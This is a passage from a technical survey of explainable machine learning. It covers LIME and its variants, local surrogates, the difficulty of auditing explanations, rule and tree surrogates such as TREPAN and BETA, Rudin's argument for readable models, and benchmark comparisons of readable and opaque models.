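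Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of LIME that computes weights from actual distances. They proved that if f is linear and there are enough copies, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values proportional to f's slopes. Features that f ignores get a coefficient of zero, as they should. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width (which they call the bandwidth).

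For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, both features matter equally, but LIME's coefficients at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, only the second coefficient disappeared. A user would conclude that x₂ was irrelevant to the prediction.

Garreau and von Luxburg then analysed the default software in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). With p bins and a wide bandwidth, the coefficient of a feature approaches

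p/(p − 1) × (average of f when the feature is in the original's bin − overall average of f)

The coefficient compares one bin with the whole range of the feature, so it isn't a slope at the input. Any two people who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if f gives them different outputs. If f rises steadily with income, the income coefficient is negative for someone in the lowest bin, as a SHAP score can be.

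In the default version, changing the bandwidth cannot make a feature disappear from the explanation of a linear f, but changing the number of bins can. Garreau and von Luxburg took training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins but all close to zero with five, because the input then fell in a central bin whose average matched the overall average. Bandwidth still matters for nonlinear models. In one trained on wine data, a coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth grew.

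In the running example, suppose both features are spread symmetrically around zero. Then x₁·x₂ averages zero both overall and within any bin of x₁, because x₂ is negative as often as positive. The formula therefore makes both coefficients zero at (2, 1), where the true slopes are 1 and 2. At the finite bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give as the default, their formula for products makes both coefficients 0.12 times the product of the two bin averages. The coefficients are then nonzero but equal, so the explanation still doesn't show that a step in x₂ has twice the effect of a step in x₁.

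### Eight methods as local approximations

LIME and its many competitors often disagree about the same prediction. Han and colleagues showed that LIME and seven other popular methods all fit a linear model to f around one input. They traced the disagreements to differences in which altered inputs the methods use and whether the linear model has to match f's outputs or its slopes.

The table applies each method to the running example at (2, 1). Switching a feature off means setting it to zero.

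| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Slopes | 1 and 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes | 1 and 2 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs | 1 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes | 2 and 2 |
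| Occlusion | One feature switched off | Outputs | 2 and 2 |
| KernelSHAP | Random features switched off, with weights from game theory | Outputs | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | Random features switched off, with more weight on close copies | Outputs | 1 and 1 if all weights are equal |

All of these scores are correct. The slopes at (2, 1) are 1 and 2. Occlusion measures how much the output falls when a feature is removed, which is 2 for either feature. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the output of 2 evenly between the features. LIME's scores depend on the kernel width, and a narrower kernel moves both from 1 towards 2. The fit in the previous example used C-LIME's recipe.

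*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth image models, LIME's coefficients also resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived LIME's limiting coefficients and showed that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

Han and colleagues propose a check for choosing between methods. If f is linear, a linear explanation should recover its weights. Methods that add noise to the input pass this check. Those that scale the input or switch features off return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a weight of 2 on a feature with the value 3 becomes 6. They found the same difference between methods when they explained a linear model of life expectancy trained on World Health Organization data.

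On/off copies can also miss a feature's effect entirely. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 3, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so the score is zero even though the function is at its steepest there.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous features and on/off methods for binary ones. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single method is best for all neighbourhoods, and their experiments with a neural network agree with it. The on/off and scaling methods were best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients were best when it added noise. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration will favour the methods built on that kind.

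Han and colleagues do not count LIME's usual form as function approximation in the strict sense when f takes continuous inputs, because g takes on/off inputs and the two functions therefore have different domains. LIME's linear model, like SHAP's additive model, can't take a new income as input.

### Anchors

Anchors, a later method from the researchers who proposed LIME, replaces the linear model with a rule whose conditions keep f's class almost constant. A rule might be "if income is above 40,000 and there are no missed payments, the model approves". A rule's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that f puts in the stated class, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions. Anchors looks for the rule with the most coverage among those with high enough precision.

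At (2, 1) in the running example, the rule "x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, so positive" has a precision of 100%. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, its coverage is 25%. Dropping the condition on x₁ would double the coverage but cut the precision to 50%. The rule handles the interaction that the linear fit missed. At (0.5, 0.5), the rule predicts the right class, while the linear fit gives −0.5, which is the wrong class. But the rule gives no numerical output, and no prediction for the other 75% of cases. At (0, 0) it does no better than the linear fit, because half of the cases in any small box around that point are positive.

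An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, which is an advantage over LIME. LIME's weights come with no such limits, so a reader has to guess how far from the input they can be trusted.

### Unstable explanations

Because LIME makes its copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned against ignoring this uncertainty. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that two runs on one image could disagree badly even with 16,384 copies each. The Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union, was below 0.4.

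They traced the problem to the default kernel width for images, σ = 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a copy with one superpixel switched off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of them off about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one superpixel off, so a run of 16,384 copies will usually contain none. The remaining weights are so small that LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit. All coefficients end up near zero, and their ranking is mostly noise.

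The default bandwidth for tables has the opposite fault. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of 0.72 to a copy with 10 of its 20 features in different bins from the input, so distance hardly matters and the explanation is barely local. They still consider this default satisfactory, because wide bandwidths keep coefficients from vanishing or changing sign.

Tan and colleagues' fix, GLIME, draws close copies more often instead of drawing copies uniformly and then down-weighting the distant ones. Each superpixel stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). They proved that the coefficients approach the same limit as LIME's, but exponentially faster. At σ = 0.25, however, that probability is about 0.9999999, so with 20 superpixels only about one copy in 440,000 would differ from the original. Better sampling can't make such a narrow kernel useful, so the kernel's width has to change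 as well.

GLIME also allows other sampling methods, such as adding Gaussian noise to the image. This addresses a separate fault in LIME, whose copies are far from the original even before weighting. On ImageNet images, the typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's pixel vector. Noise centred on the original also removes the need to choose what replaces missing superpixels, such as black or a blur. In LIME, that choice affects the explanation.

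### Newer surrogates

Three recent methods try to improve fidelity by changing where the copies lie or what kind of model LIME fits to them.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its linear model to points near the decision boundary, where f's class changes. The paper argues that if an input is far from the boundary, all its close copies may belong to one class, and then many different lines fit them equally well. The method starts with noisy copies of the input. For each copy, it searches for a small change that flips f's class, and then for another that flips it back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. A logistic regression fitted to many such pairs follows the boundary closely.

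Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with methods including LIME and GLIME on six datasets with three kinds of neural network. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations and ranked best for stability in 12, with ties in 4. These counts somewhat overstate ABLE's advantage, because four versions of it ran in every combination, giving it four chances to rank best.

ABLE also differs from LIME in what it explains. Near (2, 1) in the running example, the closest boundary is the line x₂ = 0, so the pairs all lie along that line and the fitted model depends almost entirely on x₂. The fitted model correctly identifies the smallest change that would flip the class, but it doesn't show that x₁ also affects the output.

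HF-LIME changes the sampling and the model. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, draw copies from a ball around the input, with closer copies more likely. They then fit a spline built from hinge functions, each of which is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. Products of hinges can represent interactions, so the spline could reproduce x₁·x₂ exactly.

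Across five datasets and three kinds of target, HF-LIME's root-mean-square error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. An older method called LEMON, which uses the same ball-shaped sampling with an ordinary linear model, was already 47.0% lower. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore comes from the sampling, and the spline reduces LEMON's error by a further 32.0%. The spline's advantage varied widely, as three cases with a wide kernel or a very narrow one show:

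| Data and target | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, random forest | 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.185 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The comparison is not quite fair to LIME. Shrestha and colleagues tested every method on points drawn from the ball, which is also where HF-LIME and LEMON get their training points, while LIME trains on points from elsewhere. LIME's error reached 0.848 in one case, although the outputs are probabilities and a constant prediction of 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5. HF-LIME's 32% improvement over LEMON is more informative because the two methods share a sampling scheme.

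Shrestha and colleagues' fidelity figures describe the spline, but HF-LIME shows users a score for each feature, which is the sum of the coefficients of all hinges that involve it. Users cannot recover from these scores the thresholds or products that made the spline accurate.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a tree as the local model. The method first fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, then rewrites it as a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. The network replaces hard yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits together to reduce the weighted error. The paper reports consistently higher R² than with LIME's usual surrogates on several tabular datasets, but the method takes more computation.

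They also argue that the result remains readable because a person can still trace a case from the root to a leaf. This is only approximately true, since with gradual splits a case near a threshold goes partly down both branches and its prediction mixes several leaves. Starting from an ordinary tree may also be a disadvantage where features interact. Around (0, 0) in the running example, splitting on either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves half of the cases positive on each side, so choosing one split at a time gives no basis for preferring the correct first split to any other.

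None of these three methods directly addresses unrealistic copies. LIME's default sampling for tables draws each feature independently, ignoring any correlation between them. In Burger's tests, the share of impossible records depended heavily on the dataset. ABLE and HF-LIME add noise in all directions, which can also produce impossible records. Some older variants do address the problem. DLIME fits its surrogate to real training records similar to the input, and CALIME generates copies that follow estimated causal links between features. Both need data that a person with access only to f's outputs may not have.

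### Checking explanations from outside

The methods so far assume that whoever fits the surrogate wants it to be faithful. A company that explains its own decisions may have other motives, and it controls both the model and the explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether outsiders could detect unfaithful explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive.

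In this setting, each explanation consists of a region around a case and a simple classifier for that region. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with f's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot run f on new inputs. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations disagree with f on more than a chosen share of their region.

To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. Suppose each region contains one applicant in 100,000. An auditor with 10,000 applicants would find, on average, 0.1 other applicants in any given region, so most explanations would have nothing to be checked against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general: if the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't remove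 this requirement, because any auditing method with too few cases fails on some combination of model and explanations. They also gave a method whose required number of cases grows as 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The quadrant rule for the running example would be easy to audit because a quarter of all cases fall inside the quadrant. With many features, the region an explanation covers can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either disagrees with f on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that bound is less than one case in a billion.

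The example is artificial, and the general result concerns the worst case, so neither proves that a particular lender's explanations cannot be checked. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect Anchors to be auditable on tabular data with few features. They are much more pessimistic about images, where an explanation usually applies to hardly any natural image other than the one it explains.

A reader may learn little even from a faithful explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) assumes the reader starts with a set of functions that f might be, and examines how much an explanation narrows that set. If the reader assumes little or nothing about f, common local explanations are not informative in this sense. They become informative if the reader knows that f is simple or changes only gradually. For example, a reader who is told that f's slopes at (2, 1) are 1 and 2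 learns nothing about f's behaviour at (3, 1) without some reason to think the slopes stay similar over that distance.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who could run f on inputs of their choice could generate as many test cases inside a region as they needed, instead of waiting for real applicants to fall into it.

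## Rules and trees fitted to a model or to the data

A local surrogate describes f near one input, while a decision tree or a set of if-then rules can cover every input. A developer can train the tree or rules on f's outputs to get a global surrogate, with f still in use, or on true outcomes to get a model that could replace f. A rule looks the same either way. For example, "If the applicant has missed two payments, refuse" may describe what a lender's neural network tends to do, or it may be the model that makes the decision.

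In the running example, two rules and a default reproduce every class decision:

- If x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, the case is positive.
- If x₁ < 0 and x₂ < 0, the case is positive.
- Otherwise, the case is not positive.

No single linear rule can do this, for the same reason that no weighted sum with a cut-off can represent exclusive-or.

Someone could get the two rules by imitating a network that had learned the product, or by fitting data in which the outcome really depends on the two signs.

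### Growing a tree by querying a network

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a neural network. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, or splits, and gives each case the class of the leaf it reaches. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each split divides the training cases among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by having the network label as many new cases as it needs:

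1. The network labels the training cases, and its labels replace the true outcomes.
2. TREPAN chooses which leaf to expand by multiplying the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 10% of cases and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so it comes before a leaf with 40% of cases and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
3. TREPAN collects at least 1,000 cases for that leaf. If too few training cases reach it, TREPAN makes new ones that pass all the earlier tests, drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data.
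4. It finds the best single test and tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. It stops splitting a leaf when the network gives nearly all cases there the same class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that they trained on the true outcomes.

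| Data | Cases | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |

Trees trained to imitate the network predicted the true outcomes more accurately than trees trained on those outcomes directly, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Eshbaugh found the opposite with linear surrogates. The extra labelled cases are a likely reason for TREPAN's advantage, which ranged from 10.8 points on the smallest dataset to 1.1 points on the largest. The m-of-n tests alone don't explain it, because another algorithm that used them on the true outcomes also did worse than TREPAN.

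TREPAN's trees had 9 to 12 splits on average, while C4.5's had 11 to 155. But an m-of-n split takes longer to read than a single test. If every condition is counted separately, TREPAN's trees had 21 to 36 conditions, more than C4.5's on three of the four datasets.

On the promoter data, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases. With two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so these figures imply that the tree was right on about 5.65% of cases where the network was wrong, more than half of the network's errors, and wrong on about 8.65% where the network was right. The corrections improve the tree's predictions but make it a less accurate description of the network.

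TREPAN starts each split from the best single test, so it has the same weakness with interactions as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's trees. When the running example's features are spread symmetrically around zero, no single test gives any information about the class, however often TREPAN queries the network. TREPAN would therefore choose its first split by chance, although later splits could still recover the pattern.

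*Single Tree Approximation* describes two later methods that kept the basic idea. One uses new ways of splitting that keep the tree compact, and the other uses genetic programming to evolve a single tree that imitates several networks.

### Standalone rules and if-else lists

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, trained rules directly on true outcomes. They used decision sets, whose rules have no order, and contrasted them with decision lists, which chain rules together with "else if". A rule in a list applies only to cases that match none of the rules above it. In one of their medical examples, the third line of a list predicts diabetes for patients aged at least 60 with a raised body-mass index, but it applies only to those who met neither the lung cancer rule nor the depression rule above it.

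The running example can also take the form of a list:

1. If x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, the case is positive.
2. Else if x₁ ≥ 0, it is not positive.
3. Else if x₂ < 0, it is positive.
4. Else, it is not positive.

The list gives the right class for every input. Line 3 works because only cases with a negative x₁ reach it. Someone who reads that line by itself will think that a negative x₂ makes a case positive, which is true only half the time if all four combinations of signs are equally common.

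The word "else" causes this dependence. An "if" inside another "if" does not, because it only adds a condition. Order also does not matter when every rule in a list predicts the same class and only the final default predicts the other class.

A single rule in a decision set does not always determine the prediction. A case that matches no rule gets the default class, and if a case matches several rules, a tie-breaking procedure picks one. In the 2016 experiments, the default class or the tie-breaking procedure decided 14 to 22% of cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this infrequent, but for those cases, reading a single matching rule was not enough.

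### How the rules are chosen

The algorithm starts from a pool of condition combinations that are common in the data and looks for the set of rules with the highest weighted total of seven scores. These reward

- having few rules
- having few conditions in each rule
- little overlap between rules for the same class
- little overlap between rules for different classes
- at least one rule for every class
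- few cases that a rule misclassifies
- many cases that at least one rule classifies correctly.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. But the total score is submodular, meaning that adding a rule helps less when the set already contains more rules. Because of this, smooth local search, which repeatedly adds and removes rules, can guarantee an expected score of at least two fifths of the best possible. A greedy method, which only adds the best next rule, would have no such guarantee here.

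The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because even a set with no rules can satisfy it. To keep the scores from going negative, Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract each penalty from a large constant. An empty set has no penalties, so it receives every constant whole. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 100 candidate combinations and equal weights. The two overlap scores alone give the empty set 2 × 1,000 × 100² = 20 million points. The two scores on which it gets zero are worth at most 1,000 points plus one per class, so it achieves over 99.99% of the best possible total. The guarantee would rule out the empty set only if the weight on correctly classified cases were about 30,000 times the weight on overlap, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

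Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision sets predicted bail outcomes, students' graduation and medical diagnoses almost as well as the best opaque models. Their AUROCs were 0.698, 0.751 and 0.612, against 0.712, 0.772 and 0.642 for gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. On the medical data, the decision set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions each. An older rule learner, CN2, scored 0.648 there, slightly above gradient boosting, but used 38 rules with 9.8 conditions each. The decision set therefore lost accuracy because its rules were kept few and short, not because it used rules.

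The search is also slow. *PyIDS*, by Filip and Kliegr, reports an implementation up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original.

### Two-level decision sets as surrogates

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) adapts decision sets to imitate an opaque model. Its method, BETA, groups rules under outer conditions such as "age over 50", with inner rules for what f predicts in that group. Each inner rule applies only when both its own condition and the outer one hold, so the result is an ordinary decision set in a more compact layout.

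| Term | What BETA counts |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | For each rule, the cases that meet its conditions but get a different class from f |
| Overlap | For each pair of rules, the cases that meet both |
| Coverage | The cases that meet at least one rule |
| Size | The number of rules, with a fixed upper limit |

BETA also penalises the total number of conditions and the use of the same feature in both outer and inner conditions. Its disagreement term is the 2016 misclassification term with f's class in place of the true outcome, and this substitution is enough to turn a replacement into a surrogate. The 2017 experiments used the same substitution to train the original decision sets on a network's labels for comparison.

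Disagreement ignores cases that match no rule, so an empty set has no disagreement, and only the coverage term makes the rules describe anything. BETA's search deletes and exchanges rules as long as this raises the score enough, and it is guaranteed to reach about one fifth of the best possible score. The score uses the same kind of constants as before, so with equal weights an empty set would meet this guarantee too.

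In a test on the records of about 33,000 people, BETA approximated a five-layer network that predicted depression. It matched the network's predictions on about 85% of cases with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. With five outer groups, it also reached about 85% agreement, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models. Between 95 and 98% of cases met at least one rule, and overlap was 1 to 2%.

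The later published version, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), renamed the method MUSE and reported about 80% fidelity with 10 conditions per rule. It allowed up to 20 rules, so a reader could face 200 conditions, and the explanation would still be wrong about the network's output for about one person in five.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

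Poyiadzi and colleagues describe choosing a surrogate as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is how much of the input space the surrogate applies to. In a toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched f on 92% of all inputs. They argue that on a smaller region, a seven-leaf tree could match f at least as well, or a smaller tree could match it just as well. For the same complexity and fidelity, they prefer more coverage, because a surrogate for a tiny region is of little use.

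The table applies this to the running example, assuming that all four combinations of signs are equally common.

| Explanation | Conditions | Coverage | Fidelity where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| If x₁ > 0, positive | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| If x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, positive | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| The same rule, with "not positive" as the default | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Both rules and the default | 4 | 100% | 100% |

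Shrinking the region doesn't always make the task easier. Close to (2, 1), the constant answer "positive" is exact, but around (0, 0) even the smallest region needs both rules.

Matching f's number takes a far larger tree than matching its class, because an ordinary tree predicts one constant in each leaf. Suppose the inputs are evenly spread over the square from −1 to 1. Cutting each feature into k equal intervals gives a tree with k² leaves, and if every leaf predicts its average, then

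R² = (1 − 1/k²)²

A tree with four leaves has an R² of 0.56, one with 16 leaves has 0.88, and one with 64 leaves has 0.97. The formula x₁·x₂ has an R² of 1 and is shorter than any of these trees.

### Exact copies of tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees. A single tree can always copy such an ensemble exactly by splitting on the ensemble's thresholds until the ensemble gives the same output for every case in a leaf. However, the resulting tree can be enormous.

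Whether an exact copy is readable depends on the form of the copy as well as on f. Suppose 21 trees each test a different yes-or-no feature, and the ensemble takes the majority vote. An exact copy that is a decision tree testing one feature at a time has to continue until 11 votes agree. This can happen in 2 × C(21, 10) = 705,432 ways, and each needs its own leaf. Here C(21, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 items from 21. A tree that allows TREPAN's m-of-n tests can represent the same ensemble with a single test, "at least 11 of these 21".

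Developers often extract a few rules from an ensemble and accept that the rules won't match it exactly. *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome* used SIRUS, which keeps the rules that appear most often in a forest's trees. Each of the ten rules gives one likelihood if the patient meets its condition and another if not, and the prediction is the average of the ten. The rule set is a new model derived from the forest, so its accuracy and its fidelity to the forest need separate tests.

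### Equally faithful surrogates that name different features

Suppose the running example has a third feature, x₃, which f ignores but which has the same sign as x₁ in every recorded case. Replacing x₁ with x₃ in both rules leaves their fidelity on the data at 100%. BETA could return either version, because it compares its rules with f only on recorded cases.

TREPAN would be more likely to get this right. It draws each feature independently when it makes new cases, so x₁ and x₃ will often have different signs, and the network's labels will follow x₁. But some of these cases may be impossible, like many of the altered records in Burger's tests.

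This problem affected a public controversy over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a nonlinear dependence on age, and its race term could absorb part of the error. The linear surrogate therefore could not settle whether COMPAS uses race.

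Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That would be a more accurate name for most of them.

A dishonest company could exploit the same freedom. *How do I fool you?* (2019) builds on MUSE to produce misleading explanations. If a lender's model relied on race, for example, the lender could remove race from the candidate conditions and let postcodes take its place, perhaps with little loss of fidelity.

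Correlated features also affect which attribution method describes a model best. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt models' predictions by adding up an explanation's effects for each feature, without further fitting. With independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence curves, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. On real datasets with correlated features, SHAP did best.

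### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and deploy readable ones instead. Her main reason is that a readable explanation that matched f on every input could replace f, and any other explanation is wrong about f for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with f on 90% of inputs, a reader who can't tell which 10% it gets wrong has little reason to trust it on any input.

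Rudin also points out that a developer with an opaque model and a surrogate has to debug both, and that a judge who sees only a score may not know what it leaves out. The COMPAS score, for example, does not account for how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. With three inputs, the figure would be 3%.

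Rudin's proposed replacement for COMPAS does need only three inputs: age, sex and number of prior offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is an if-else list, but its three rules can be read in any order because they all predict an arrest. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

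The CORELS algorithm produced the list by minimising the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. CORELS avoids checking every possible list by proving that large groups of them can't contain the best one. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute and proved that it was the best.

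The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts could have a public model that works equally well, but it doesn't test a readable model against a complex one.

A 2018 credit-scoring competition is a better test. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries.

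### Replies to Rudin

The dilemma leaves out explanations that cover only some inputs. In the running example, the Anchors rule applies only when both features are positive. It always agrees with f on those inputs, but it can't replace f because most inputs don't meet its conditions. An applicant asking about her own case may need only a rule that holds for people like her.

The 90% example also leaves out a way to detect some wrong explanations. Anyone who can run f can compare its prediction with the surrogate's on the case at hand and withhold the explanation if the two differ. This check catches wrong predictions, but not surrogates that make the right prediction from the wrong feature, like the rules that used x₃, so Rudin's point about features is stronger than the dilemma. The check also doesn't help people who can't run f, including most of those affected by its decisions.

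Some data may not allow an accurate simple model. Rudin's claim that readable models usually do as well as complex ones is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A short list of rules about single pixels would be useless for recognising birds. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and base the prediction on the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But they also learn how to measure similarity in a way nobody can read, so, as in a concept bottleneck model, only the later steps of the computation are readable.

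Another difficulty is that the person who needs an explanation often can't replace the model. A journalist or outside auditor has to study the system its owner deployed. Rudin recognises that companies can profit from keeping models secret and sees no solution except policy, such as paying developers a lump sum for a public model. Until such policies exist, a surrogate may be the only option for outsiders, and it carries the same risks as in the COMPAS case.

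Some developers prefer an opaque model even when they are free to choose. *Prognostication and Risk Factors for Cystic Fibrosis via Automated Machine Learning* separates prediction from explanation, on the grounds that readable models such as decision trees often have only modest accuracy. Its software selects the most accurate model it can find, then fits rules, used only for explanation, that link patients' characteristics to risk groups. Rudin opposes this arrangement, and whether it is justified depends on how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

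*No silver bullet* argues that even readable models need explaining. For example, a rule list might approve anyone with an income above 40,000, then anyone who owns a home, and refuse everyone else. For a homeowner with a low income, the path through the list mentions both facts, but owning a home is enough for approval whatever the income. *No silver bullet* therefore explains each prediction by a set of features that guarantees it, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Such a set is easy to find by eye in a three-line list, but harder to find in larger trees and lists.

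### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within some margin of the best. Because data are limited, the set may contain many different models. If it is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a readable one.

Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and a large Rashomon set does not guarantee it. If data follow the running example without noise, many networks will predict the class almost perfectly, but no linear rule will be nearly as accurate. The set does contain the two-rule model, so whether a developer finds a readable model depends on which forms they try. Noise should make a simple model more likely to be in the set, because it limits the accuracy of even the best model. That may be why three rules predict arrests as well as COMPAS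 does, since arrests depend on many things that no dataset records.

Two yes-or-no models that are each right 70% of the time could disagree on up to 60% of cases. A readable model from the Rashomon set may therefore explain f poorly even if it is accurate enough to replace it. Replacing f could also change the outcome for many people, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a readable model that mostly adds up one curve per feature. In one of three settings, the EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained network. Its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks, so some people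 would get noticeably different risk estimates from models with nearly equal overall scores.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

In the cardiovascular study, the loss was negligible. The EBM trailed no competitor by more than 0.005, the margin the researchers had fixed in advance. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. However, one study of survey data can't establish a general rule.

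Broader benchmarks show a large gap for the simplest readable models. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on 51 tabular datasets by Elo, based on how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

| Method | Elo rating | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
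|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% |

All three methods were tuned, and each used an ensemble of several versions. The 613-point Elo gap implies that LightGBM would beat linear models about 97% of the time. Elo ratings can exaggerate small differences, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. For example, CatBoost's lead over the EBM in the cardiovascular study would count as a full win. The error figures are more informative, and they also show linear models doing substantially worse.

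But linear models are not representative of readable models in general. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently among the best at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression could in principle return x₁·x₂ itself. No method was reliably ahead at choosing between two classes. Methods that explicitly search for the smallest model took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much of the gap the better readable methods close.

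Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability. That comparison concentrated on additive models.

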